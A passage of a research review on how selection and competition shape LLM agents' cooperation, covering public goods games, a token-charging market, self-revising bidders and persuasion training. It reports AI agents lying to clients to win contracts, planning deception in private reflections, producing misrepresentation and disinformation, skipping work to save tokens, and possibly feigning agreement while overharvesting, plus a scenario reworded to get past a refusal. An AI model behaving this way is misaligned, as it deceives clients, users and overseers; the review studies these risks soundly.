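In the public goods game, Gemini's programs maintained fairly high welfare even when all of them were Selfish, because many of its Selfish programs started by cooperating. Claude's and GPT's programs did much worse once the Collective share fell to around 40%. With a Selfish majority, GPT's programs came close to the lowest possible welfare.

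In the collective risk game, adding Collective programs raised welfare only until they made up about half the group, because contributions beyond the threshold are wasted. Claude's programs needed a Collective share of about 40% to achieve high welfare, and Gemini's needed about 50%. In the common-pool game, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 even an entirely Collective group achieved only half the possible welfare. Entirely Collective groups of Claude's or GPT's programs did well at every size.

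A model that did well in these tests could still be displaced. Gemini had the most robust programs in the public goods game, but when users could switch models in groups of 64, 65% ended up with Selfish GPT and 18% with Gemini under either instruction. A developer could test a model against copies of itself, find that the copies cooperate, and still lose users to a model that does better at others' expense.

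### Stronger selection and the Selfish label

Willis and colleagues repeated the simulations with selection four times weaker and four times stronger. In large groups, welfare stayed at or below 26% at every intensity. In the public goods game with groups of four, stronger selection reduced cooperation and welfare. The Collective share fell from 53% at β = 0.25 to 18% at β = 4, and welfare from 71% to 49%.

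In the common-pool game with groups of four, raising β from 1 to 4 reduced the Collective share from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose from 91% to 94%. At β = 4, Selfish Gemini users made up 87% of the population, and in small groups Gemini's Selfish programs harvest little enough to preserve the stock. The Selfish instruction spread here without the damage it caused elsewhere, so the share of users with that instruction is a poor measure of harm unless one also knows what their programs do.

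### Why aggressive strategies lose in pairs

An earlier study, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), had a more hopeful result with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 25 strategies each under "aggressive", "cooperative" and "neutral" instructions, for each of three styles of prompt. Twelve agents then played matches of 1,000 rounds against one another, drawing a new strategy for each match from the set for their attitude. A Moran process copied agents in proportion to their payoffs until only one attitude was left.

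When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, aggressive agents would have taken over in a third of runs by chance alone. With the standard prompt, they took over in 14% of runs for ChatGPT-4o and 4% for Claude.

ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies beat cooperative ones, earning 2.09 per round to their opponents' 1.55. But cooperative strategies earned 3.00 with each other, so the aggressive ones did worse overall unless they were already common. Adami and Hintze found the same weakness in zero-determinant strategies.

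Judging by the payoffs, aggression stops being a disadvantage when roughly eight of the twelve agents are aggressive. In runs that began with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, an aggressive agent's average payoffs against its eleven opponents add up to 21.37 and a cooperative agent's to 21.38, so selection between them was almost exactly neutral at the start. Aggressive agents took over in 66% of these runs, about the same as their initial share of the population.

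Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the same method to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 500 runs per condition. From an equal start, cooperative agents took over more often than either other type in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. That count is not robust, because cooperative and neutral strategies often behaved almost identically. With the standard prompt, Claude's populations ended up cooperative in 49% of runs and neutral in 49%. A stronger result is that aggressive agents took over in only 2% to 27% of runs, always less than the one-third expected by chance.

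When each action had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake, aggressive agents took over more often in all 12 combinations. The 2025 study suggests that this happens because an agent cannot be sure whether a single defection was an attempt to exploit it or an accident, so an aggressor that defects sparingly is harder to identify. When populations with these mistakes also began with an aggressive majority, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs.

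In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, one of each developer's own models turned that developer's strategies into code, so bad coding could have looked like a difference in strategy. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) removed this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for strategies from four Chinese models. When the types started in equal numbers and agents made no mistakes, aggressive agents still took over in at most 23% of runs. Cooperative agents were the most frequent winners in only 6 of 12 combinations, compared with 9 of 12 when a different model wrote the code. The disadvantage of aggressive strategies therefore seems more reliable than the advantage of cooperative strategies over neutral ones.

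### What explains the different outcomes?

GPT-5.4 Mini produced very different results in the two lines of research. In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard prompt, its aggressive strategies took over only 2% of populations. But its Selfish programs made up 65% of the population in the large-group public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

The disagreement probably comes from the games and the strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the selection process or the population size might account for it, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. Averaged over the three types of opponent, GPT's aggressive strategies earned 1.06 per round and its cooperative ones earned 2.32. Starting from an equal mix, any process that favours copying higher payoffs would therefore tend to spread the cooperative strategies. A different process could change how quickly or reliably they spread,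 but it would not make aggression more profitable.

Group size clearly affects cooperation, because Willis and colleagues changed it from 4 to 64 while keeping the models, programs and imitation rule the same. But even in groups of four, 82% of users were Selfish in the collective risk game.

Reciprocity between two players is probably just as important. An agent that stops cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma hurts only the partner that exploited it, whereas in a public goods game it hurts everyone in the group. If two copies of GPT's typical Collective program are grouped with two players that never contribute, they keep contributing and earn 1 per round, while the defectors earn 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, a tit-for-tat player would lose out to each defector only once. Repetition matters too, since *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas.

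*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compared two-player and four-player games using a single model, Gemma 3 12B. Some agents were told to be benevolent, some to deceive others for their own benefit, and some only to maximise their payoff. Agents could message each other, and the deceivers broke 84% of their promises to cooperate.

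In the two-player prisoner's dilemma with messages, deceivers earned less than benevolent agents against every type of opponent, so replicator dynamics would eliminate them. In the four-player game, agents chose between harvesting apples and cleaning, which paid nothing but kept the shared resource from deteriorating. A single deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 per round, while the others earned 1.38 each. Without messages, the gap narrowed to 3.76 versus 2.14. The two games differ in more than the number of players, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of group size. The results show that messages can protect cooperators who are able to withdraw from a deceiver, but can help the deceiver if the cooperators are unable to withdraw.

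The effect of anonymity is harder to assess because none of these experiments changed it alone. The programs in the 512-user study could not tell who had defected, so they could not retaliate against specific defectors. But small groups in the common-pool game did very well under the same restriction. Information about individuals is also not always enough to sustain cooperation, since GPT-4o's agents became less generous in the donor game even though they could see what their partners had done.

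The instructions may matter more than any of this. "Aggressive" describes a way of playing, whereas "selfish" describes a goal. In a match of 1,000 rounds, a player who defects on a cooperative partner gains 2 points once, then loses 2 points in every later round of mutual defection. A model aiming only to maximize its own payoff should therefore write something close to tit-for-tat. The neutral strategies in the 2025 study were mostly like this, although the models had not been told to be kind. So self-interested strategies may be among the winners in the prisoner's dilemma, while the same self-interest could lead to defection in a group of 64. The two sets of results would then be compatible.

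### When agents can read each other's programs

Cooperators might do better when agents are fully transparent to each other rather than anonymous. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied games in which each agent submits a program that can read its opponent's source code before choosing a move. Such a program could be written to cooperate only with programs that will cooperate in return, which would make cooperation safer than it is between agents that know nothing about each other.

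Language models can read such code fairly well. The researchers gave them 239 programs for the prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time even with the comments removed and the informative class names replaced.

Agents based on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play each other. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others could use deception where it helped. Each pair played ten matches, and between matches both agents could see the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own.

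One of the games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains a point for a coin of its own colour and loses two points when its opponent takes one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation to see which type of agent would spread:

| Game | Stable outcome | What happens to the other types |
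| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin Game | Plain payoff maximisers | Cooperative and deceptive agents disappear from every mixed population |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Either cooperative or deceptive agents | The starting mix determines which type takes over |

Transparency therefore did not guarantee cooperation, but agents instructed to deceive did not do substantially better than their opponents in direct play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did well in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like tit-for-tat are effective and easy to program. The Coin Game requires spatial planning, and a good cooperative strategy for it is harder to program.

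The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when the agents relied more on what they had learned between matches. Ordinary reciprocity may therefore explain the stability of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma better than code-reading does. The analysis covers only three types of agent, playing in pairs, so it does not show whether being able to read opponents' code would help in the large groups where cooperation failed.

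### Selection among strategies and changes in the models

None of these experiments changed a model's weights. In the prisoner's dilemma populations and the 512-user study, the models wrote all the strategies in advance, and selection only determined how common each type became. After 2,000 generations, a Selfish GPT user was still running one of the original 512 programs. The donor game allowed more change because newcomers rewrote the advice they received, but the underlying model stayed the same. In the open-source games, agents revised their programs between matches, but the replicator analysis then treated the three types as fixed.

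A developer can change the outcome much faster by releasing a new model. With the standard prompt and an equal start, aggressive agents took over in 14% of runs for ChatGPT-4o but only 2% for GPT-5.4 Mini. That difference came from whatever OpenAI changed between the two models, and a later model could reverse it. Evidence about which strategies spread today may therefore not hold for strategies written by other models.

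The behaviour of a fixed model can also differ from what selection would favour. In an evolutionary model by Han and colleagues, selection favoured defectors as payoffs grew. When they had five language models play the prisoner's dilemma at ten payoff scales, the language models as a group shifted away from defection as payoffs grew. At the eight largest scales, the language models' play most closely resembled unconditional defection in 26% to 31% of cases, while defectors made up 45% to 100% of the evolutionary populations.

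Nobody had copied or discarded these agents according to their payoffs, so this does not refute the evolutionary model. But it is a reason not to infer the result of selection from a model's current behavior. A company might find that its agents cooperate more as the stakes rise, yet users might still copy the few that defect.

### What can a selfish instruction show?

Telling an agent that it is selfish does not reliably make it behave selfishly. Han and colleagues added one line to each agent's prompt, describing it as either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest payoff scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite responded as expected, but Qwen3 still cooperated 68 percentage points more often when told it was selfish. Han and colleagues did not identify the cause,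 but their prompt described a criminal interrogation, so some models may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police.

A label can also make agents sound more cooperative than they are. In the experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, benevolent agents were the most likely to take over in the two-player game with messages, yet they intended to cooperate in only about a third of rounds. Selection favoured them even though a population of them would earn 1.90 per round, less than the 2.33 that neutral agents earned among themselves.

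Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategies can make their labels even less accurate. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this, aggressive strategies took over in 23% of runs from an equal start, up from 2%. But they had also become much more cooperative, which raised their earnings against each other from 1.00 to 2.43 per round. A population of them would therefore do far better than a population of the original versions.

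Prompting models to be selfish still provides useful evidence if researchers check what the resulting strategies do. It shows whether a kind of exploitation succeeds in a particular game and whether it would spread among users who copy successful strategies. A positive result is more informative than a negative one. If strategies that a model wrote on request can take over groups of 64, a better exploiter probably could too. But if they fail, the model may have written poor exploiters or refused to write good ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic researchers sharing their findings, so the experimenters changed the setting to commercial engineering.

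These experiments provide much less evidence about whether selfishness would arise on its own. In the 512-user study, a Collective user could become Selfish through a single random switch because the researchers had already prepared a full set of Selfish programs. In a real population, someone would first have to write a selfish instruction, or a series of small edits would have to produce one. The simulations do not estimate how often either would happen.

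Agents that evolved to be selfish might also behave differently from agents told to be selfish. A model told to be selfish writes a strategy that imitates a selfish agent, often by defecting openly from the first round. Selection would instead keep the strategies that scored well, which might cooperate for most of a game and defect only when nobody can respond. The donor game comes closer to testing this, because no agent was told to be selfish and the strategies could change between generations. GPT-4o's agents did become less generous in that game, but there was no neutral control, so it is uncertain whether selection caused the change.

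## Can selection produce harmful behaviour that nobody rewarded or intended?

A selfish strategy spreads when exploiting others raises its fitness. Selection can also spread harmful behaviour that adds nothing to fitness, if that behaviour tends to occur together with a trait that does. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other.

Chickens bred for meat are a well-known example. In fifty years, their growth rate rose from about 25 grams a day to 100, mostly through breeding. Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, assessed 51,000 birds from 176 commercial flocks at an average age of 40 days. More than a quarter walked poorly, and 3.3% could hardly walk. Breeders did not want lame birds, but it is hard to say which change made them lame. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* warns against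 blaming selection for growth alone, since body weight, breast muscle and body proportions all changed together and may jointly strain the legs.

*Lecture 6*, a set of course notes on selection on multiple traits, gives formulas for how far each trait moves in one generation. If breeders choose parents by trait x, and y is another trait, then

change in x = i × h_x² × σ_x

change in y = i × h_x × h_y × r × σ_y

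Here i is how far the chosen parents exceed the average in x, measured in standard deviations, and σ is a trait's standard deviation. The heritability, h², is the share of a trait's variation that comes from inherited differences, and r is the correlation between the inherited influences on the two traits. Suppose i is 1, both heritabilities are 0.25 and r is −0.8. Then x rises by 0.25 standard deviations and y falls by 0.2. If the heritability of y is 0.64 instead, y falls by 0.32, so y changes more than x even though the breeders selected only for x.

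Selecting for one trait doesn't change another if the two are uncorrelated. *Correlated Response on Growth Traits and Their Variabilities* describes rabbits that breeders selected for ovulation rate for ten generations. Compared with a control population preserved by freezing, the selected rabbits showed no correlated change in growth. Selection therefore doesn't always have side effects, and we have to measure traits to find out which are linked.

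### A market that charged for words

Pilgrim and colleagues designed their simulated market around a link they already knew about between accuracy and token use. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models produce and that providers usually charge for. Models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, which uses more tokens, so accuracy and token use should rise and fall together.

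The 20 agents in each run began with reworded copies of the same two-sentence system prompt. In each of 25 rounds, they all received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and their only tool was for submitting an answer. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market also fined agents 500 for each wrong answer but let them use tokens for free. The other charged 1 unit per token but didn't fine errors.

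When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded version of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reworded the prompts and had as little information about the market as the agents did.

Both markets were harsh at first. At the initial accuracy of 37%, an agent that paid fines lost an average of 215 units a round, and it needed 80% accuracy to break even. At the initial 309 tokens per answer, an agent that paid for tokens lost 209 units a round, and it had to use no more than 100 to break even. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with the neutral condition, which had no payments or bankruptcies:

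| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Late prompts from the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations". The market that charged for tokens produced "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

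When two traits change together, it usually takes statistics to tell which one affected fitness. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) provided a standard method for this. In the token market, the payment rule is enough to tell, because two agents that used the same number of tokens earned the same amount, even if one was always right and the other always wrong. Accuracy fell only because the agents that saved tokens were also the ones that skipped the working.

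Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was still 0.78 in the neutral condition, so it came from the model rather than from either market. Someone who had measured it in that condition could have predicted the collapse before charging for tokens, if they had thought to check accuracy. The correlation also depends on the agents' tools, since an agent with a calculator could probably give a correct answer in very few tokens.

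Adding a small fine for errors to the token market might not have protected accuracy. With both charges in place, an agent with the final averages from the market with fines (94% accuracy, 443 tokens) would do better than one with the final averages from the token market (10% accuracy, 160 tokens) only if the fine were above about 337 units, more than three times the payment for an answer. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing such mixed markets but have not yet done so.

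### What the neutral condition rules out

Rewording alone is a poor explanation for the collapse in accuracy in the token market. It could have lowered accuracy if Claude's new prompts had tended to be more careless than the old ones, but in the neutral condition, where Claude reworded prompts without selection, accuracy rose if anything. Final accuracy was 10% with selection and 67% in the neutral condition, a significant difference.

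The neutral condition is less informative about the market with fines, where rewording and selection may both have raised accuracy. Taken at face value, the neutral results suggest that rewording could account for about half of the rise from 37% to 94%. This is probably an overestimate, because the neutral runs had 48 replacements each and the runs with fines had only about 19. Final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than without selection, but token use was not, so selection may have contributed little to the longer answers in that market.

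Unrelated traits could also have spread by chance. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, so they could all have inherited unrelated traits from that founder's prompt. This might explain a fall in accuracy in one run, but accuracy did not rise in any of the ten.

The experiment shows harmful adaptation but not the breakdown of cooperation, because the agents never traded, communicated or shared a resource, and they had no norm of restraint to break.

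The harm is hypothetical, because no customer in the simulation relied on the answers. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result to selfish behaviour as Hendrycks describes it. The comparison is fair with respect to effects, since the agents kept collecting 100 units for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. A real customer who checked the answers would stop paying, which would make the token market more like the one with fines. The danger is greatest when buyers cannot or do not check the work.

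### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

The agents in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) knew exactly what they were competing for, unlike those in the market. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which two bidders compete for a contract. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly claim to meet both requirements.

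The client, played by GPT-4o, chose a winner based only on what the bidders said. A separate GPT-4o auditor compared those statements with the bidders' true abilities. One bidder then revised its instructions based on the outcome. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the models' win rates rose from 2–10% before self-revision to 20–48% after it. The share of sessions with at least one false claim rose from 84–94% to 90–98%, and the share of turns with one rose from 36–64% to 48–78%. Self-revision therefore made deception more frequent but didn't create it, since most of these agents were already lying in nearly every session before they revised anything.

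The win rates are hard to interpret. The "before" figures match those from contests in which each bidder made a single proposal, but the agents that revised themselves took part in five-turn sessions. Also, in the single-proposal contests with Qwen, one bidder won 8% of the contracts and the other won 4%, although the client was supposed to pick one of them every time.

Debates of several turns without revision are a fairer baseline. GPT-5 won 16% to 18% of these and made false claims in 34% to 38% of its turns. After revision, it won 48% and made false claims in 78% of its turns. This is evidence that deception really increased, at least for GPT-5. But Gemini won 78% of its debates against Qwen without revision and only 36% of its contests after revision, so win rates may depend more on the opponent than on revision.

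Ying and colleagues also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which would mean that rare honest bidders could not spread among deceivers. But their experiment had no population of bidders. One bidder revised its instructions once, its opponent never revised its own, and neither was copied.

Researchers could test the claim properly without much difficulty by matching honest bidders against deceptive ones and measuring how often each type wins. If bidders meet in pairs, are equally likely to get either role, and leave copies in proportion to the contracts they win, this win rate determines whether deception is stable. Two deceivers each win half the time when they meet, so deception is stable if an honest bidder wins less than half of its contests against deceivers. A rare deceiver can then also invade a population of honest bidders, because it wins more than half of its contests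 against them.

A smaller test with three models and ten scenarios comes closest to including an honest bidder. Before revising, some agents received advice to win without lying, and others received advice to deceive. Gemini won every contest after the advice not to lie, and Kimi K2 won 90% after the advice to deceive. However, agents advised not to lie still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. With that advice, Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without advice. The test therefore provides little information about how well an honest bidder would do.

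The best evidence that deception gives an advantage is that it worked in new settings. Ying and colleagues took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Qwen's strategy won every time with deceptive advice and 67% of the time with honest advice. But lying had no later consequences in these contests, because the client never found out the truth and a bidder could not lose future work for past false claims.

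The experiment also had no equivalent of the market's neutral condition. Ying and colleagues call revision without advice "neutral", but those agents still knew whether they had won. Self-revision can cause harm even without competition. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories, and could introduce security flaws into tools they made for themselves. Researchers could test how much of the bidders' deception came from competition by giving some agents random results to reflect on.

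### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the weights of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, by training them to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, each chose the one they preferred. Training made the model more likely to produce the message the majority chose, along with the model's reasoning behind it. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The prompts told the models to stay true to the source material.

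El and Zou tested each trained model on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Measure | Qwen, before to after | Llama, before to after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate against the untrained model: sales | 50% to 50.5% | 50% to 55.9% |
| Win rate: elections | 50% to 53.0% | 50% to 54.9% |
| Win rate: social media | 50% to 57.5% | 50% to 52.4% |
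| Sales pitches with misrepresentation | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Speeches with populist language | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Speeches with disinformation | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe acts | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14% rise came from text feedback and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

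The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. In Llama's posts it fell from about 80 to 57, even though they also became more popular. So posts can become more popular with this audience without more disinformation, and whether disinformation rises or falls seems to depend on the model. The test for disinformation was crude, because it flagged any number that wasn't in the source, even if the number was true.

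El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language increased again, by 18% and 19% on average across the models and methods. Disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The increases in misrepresentation and populism therefore seem more reliable than the others. The reported margins of error cover only variation between repeated runs of the GPT-4o check, not variation from retraining the models.

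The gains in persuasion carried over to people, at least for sales. Participants preferred the pitches from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This doesn't show that they preferred misleading pitches, because very few of the pitches were misleading.

The experiment trained models under competition rather than selecting among agents. Both messages in each training contest came from the same model, and no model replaced another. The experiment also lacked a neutral control, such as a model trained on messages picked at random. Further training on a model's own writing might change how often it invents details, regardless of what the audience prefers.

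### Side effects and useful lies

The three experiments involve different processes and different victims:

| | Pilgrim and colleagues | Ying and colleagues | El and Zou |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What carries the change forward | A reworded prompt, copied from a profitable agent | Instructions that the agent rewrote for itself | The model's weights |
| What brings success | Correct answers in one market, few tokens in the other | Winning the contract | Being the audience's choice |
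| Does the agent know the incentive? | No | Yes, and it sees the result | Its prompt states the goal, and training reflects the audience's choices |
| Who would be harmed | Customers who rely on wrong answers | Clients and honest bidders | Customers, voters and readers |

Only the market experiment clearly shows harm that nobody rewarded. Its wrong answers earned nothing extra and came with using fewer tokens. But a bidder's lie can win the contract, so the client may reward deception without knowing it. El and Zou's results could be either kind of harm. They could find out which by checking whether messages with invented details won more often than those without.

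The remedy depends on this difference. If lies win contracts, a client who checks the bidders' claims can remove the advantage of lying. The token market had no such advantage to remove, so somebody would have to reward accuracy or give the agents a way to be accurate without using many tokens.

Whether an agent intends to deceive also affects what a monitor could detect. Ying and colleagues found in the bidders' private reflections that Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns when it revised without advice. Someone reading those reflections could have caught it. The silent calculators had no plan to deceive, so a monitor could have discovered the problem only by checking their arithmetic.

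## What happens when capable selfish agents join a cooperative group?

A selfish agent can harm a group even if nobody copies it. For example, an agent from a harsh market that rewarded aggression might join a fishery or a booking service whose members mostly limit what they take. The damage depends on how much the agent takes, whether it persuades others to do the same, and what the group can do about it.

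### A greedy newcomer in a fishing village

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested this with GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource. In the fishery version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then learn what everyone caught and discuss it in a group chat. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so five agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, with shepherds sharing a pasture and factory owners sharing a river that their production pollutes.

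The most successful model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. In the newcomer test, four GPT-4o agents shared the resource for three months before a fifth joined. In the fishery, the newcomer's instructions were to expand its business and make money, even if this meant breaking rules and leaving no fish in the lake.

| Scenario | Runs that lasted 12 months, without and with the newcomer | Average months survived | Equality of harvests (100 = equal) |
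| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fishery | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 12 to 12 | 98 to 86 |
| Pasture | 1 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 6.6 to 4.4 | 95 to 87 |
| Pollution | 2 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 9.2 to 3.4 | 91 to 43 |

Overall, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, but none of that decline came from the fishery. The fishing village became less equal and overfished slightly more often, but it always lasted the year. Its average catch was 81 tons per agent with the newcomer and 71 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison Piatti and colleagues published for the fishery looks worse, but its baseline of 108.8 tons matches their result for a different model, GPT-4-turbo.

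The other two scenarios are weaker tests of a cooperative norm, because GPT-4o's agents often failed there without any newcomer. In the pollution runs, the reported average survival time of 3.4 months and its standard deviation imply that at least two of the five communities collapsed within the first three months, before the newcomer had produced anything. The pasture results are more suggestive, because all five pastures collapsed in the month the newcomer arrived or the month after. But only one in five had lasted the year in the original experiment, so the agents may not have had much of a cooperative norm for the newcomer to break.

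Two design features also make the newcomer's effect hard to isolate. The four original agents' instructions included a line about caring for their village and its people, which the baseline agents did not get. Also, four agents can each take 12.5 tons from a full lake without reducing its stock, so even a considerate fifth agent would force them to cut back. A useful control would be a newcomer with the same instructions as everyone else.

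The group could at least sometimes change the newcomer's behaviour, even though the villagers had no power to fine or exclude it. In one published conversation, the newcomer has just caught 40 of the month's 80 tons of fish. When another agent raises the danger of overfishing, the newcomer admits it was too aggressive and offers to work out a sustainable plan. In an example run, the newcomer took a large harvest when it arrived and smaller ones afterwards.

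The newcomer may have had a selfish reason to listen. If each of the four villagers takes 10 tons, the newcomer can take the remaining 60 once and destroy the fishery, or take 10 tons a month for the remaining nine months, for a total of 90. If it could persuade the villagers to take only 5 tons each, it could catch 30 tons a month, or 270 in total, without the fish ever declining. A newcomer that gives in after one conversation is therefore a fairly mild test. A more capable one might agree to everything in the chat and quietly look for a larger share.

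### Groups that begin altruistic, selfish or mixed

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, varied the attitudes of a whole group rather than adding one agent. Their agents also shared a fishery, but nobody gave them a formula linking their actions to their earnings. Each round, an agent chose how hard to fish, ate a fixed amount and saved the rest. An agent could also pay to punish another, and it saw how some of the others were doing. The agents then proposed rules and voted on them, and the winning rule guided the next round. A run ended when the fish ran out, when any agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

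Altruistic agents started with beliefs such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish agents with beliefs about maximising their catch. Mixed groups contained both types. The researchers ran seven models in a harsh environment and in a rich one, where the fish population regrew three times as fast.

In the harsh environment, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o survived longer when they started as altruists, while smaller models used up the fish early whatever their starting attitudes. In the rich environment, the smaller models often survived longer when they started selfish, because altruists sometimes fished so little that one of them starved. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival time in the rich environment, while starting attitudes explained only 2%.

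A group's initial attitude, whether selfish or altruistic, therefore did not guarantee its outcome. However, selfishness was a weaker condition here than in GovSim, because each agent started with a belief it could revise, whereas the GovSim newcomer had a standing instruction. The results are better evidence about whether selfish attitudes persist among agents that can change their minds than about how a group copes with a committed exploiter.

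Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the system for three of the models. With neither the vote nor information about others' success, groups lasted 16 rounds on average. With only the information, they lasted about 18. With only the vote, groups that began selfish lasted 38 rounds, and some did better than under the full system, which had both. The researchers suggest that selfish agents who can see who is doing well imitate short-term winners. This resembles individual selection. An agent that overfishes looks successful for several rounds before the fish stock visibly declines, and by then others may have copied it.

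### When people adopt selfish AI

*Norms for Beneficial A.I* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2020) models a population of 500 people who decide whether to use selfish agents. They play one another in games whose payoffs vary each time. A person without AI sees the payoffs only roughly, while an AI sees them exactly and can predict what such a person will do. A selfish AI uses this knowledge to maximise its owner's payoff, while a utilitarian AI maximises the two players' combined payoff. Two selfish AIs cannot predict each other, so neither has an advantage when they meet.

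People copy more successful people under the Fermi rule, but they can buy an AI only if their own payoff is above its price of 37. At the start, 10% of the population used one of four types of AI, in equal shares. By the end, 54% used selfish AI and 46% used none:

| Population | Average payoff of AI users | Average payoff of people without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody uses AI | – | 149 |
| 54% use selfish AI | 370 | −104 |
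| Everyone uses selfish AI | 150 | – |
| Everyone uses utilitarian AI | 378 | – |

At 54% adoption, the average across the whole population is about 152, almost the same as without AI. Selfish AI therefore moved wealth from non-adopters to adopters without reducing the total. People who had not adopted early could no longer afford to, because their payoffs had fallen too low.

The adopters' extra income comes from people without AI, so it shrinks as those people become fewer. Fernandes and colleagues compared populations that had the same share of AI users but whose AIs were either all selfish or all utilitarian. Once about 80% of people use AI, the users would do better if all their AIs were utilitarian. At a price of 37, adoption stopped well short of that point. When AI was free, everyone adopted it and 89% of the population ended up with the selfish type. Inequality was low again, but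 people were no better off than before AI existed.

No individual can escape this problem by choosing a utilitarian AI instead of a selfish one, because a utilitarian AI will sacrifice its owner's payoff whenever someone else gains more than the owner loses. This is a social dilemma in which buying a selfish AI is the act of defecting.

The researchers also modelled a compromise, an AI that helps its owner while trying to leave people without AI no worse off, on average, than if they had played another person. When it was the only AI available, about 40% of people used it. They averaged 168 and everyone else averaged 172, so both groups did better than without AI. But it lost out to selfish AI when both were available.

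Equal access doesn't guarantee equal benefits either. In a separate calculation, people cooperate within their own group and defect against outsiders. Everyone receives the same AI, which only reduces their mistakes. If one group makes up 75% of the population, each of its members gains about 1.7 times as much from the AI as a member of the minority. The AI helps people discriminate more reliably, which benefits the majority more because its members meet their own group more often.

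This model includes no reputations, sanctions or shared resource, so it shows what a capability gap can do when nothing restrains its use. It does not test whether an existing norm would hold.

### How a few machines can change human behaviour

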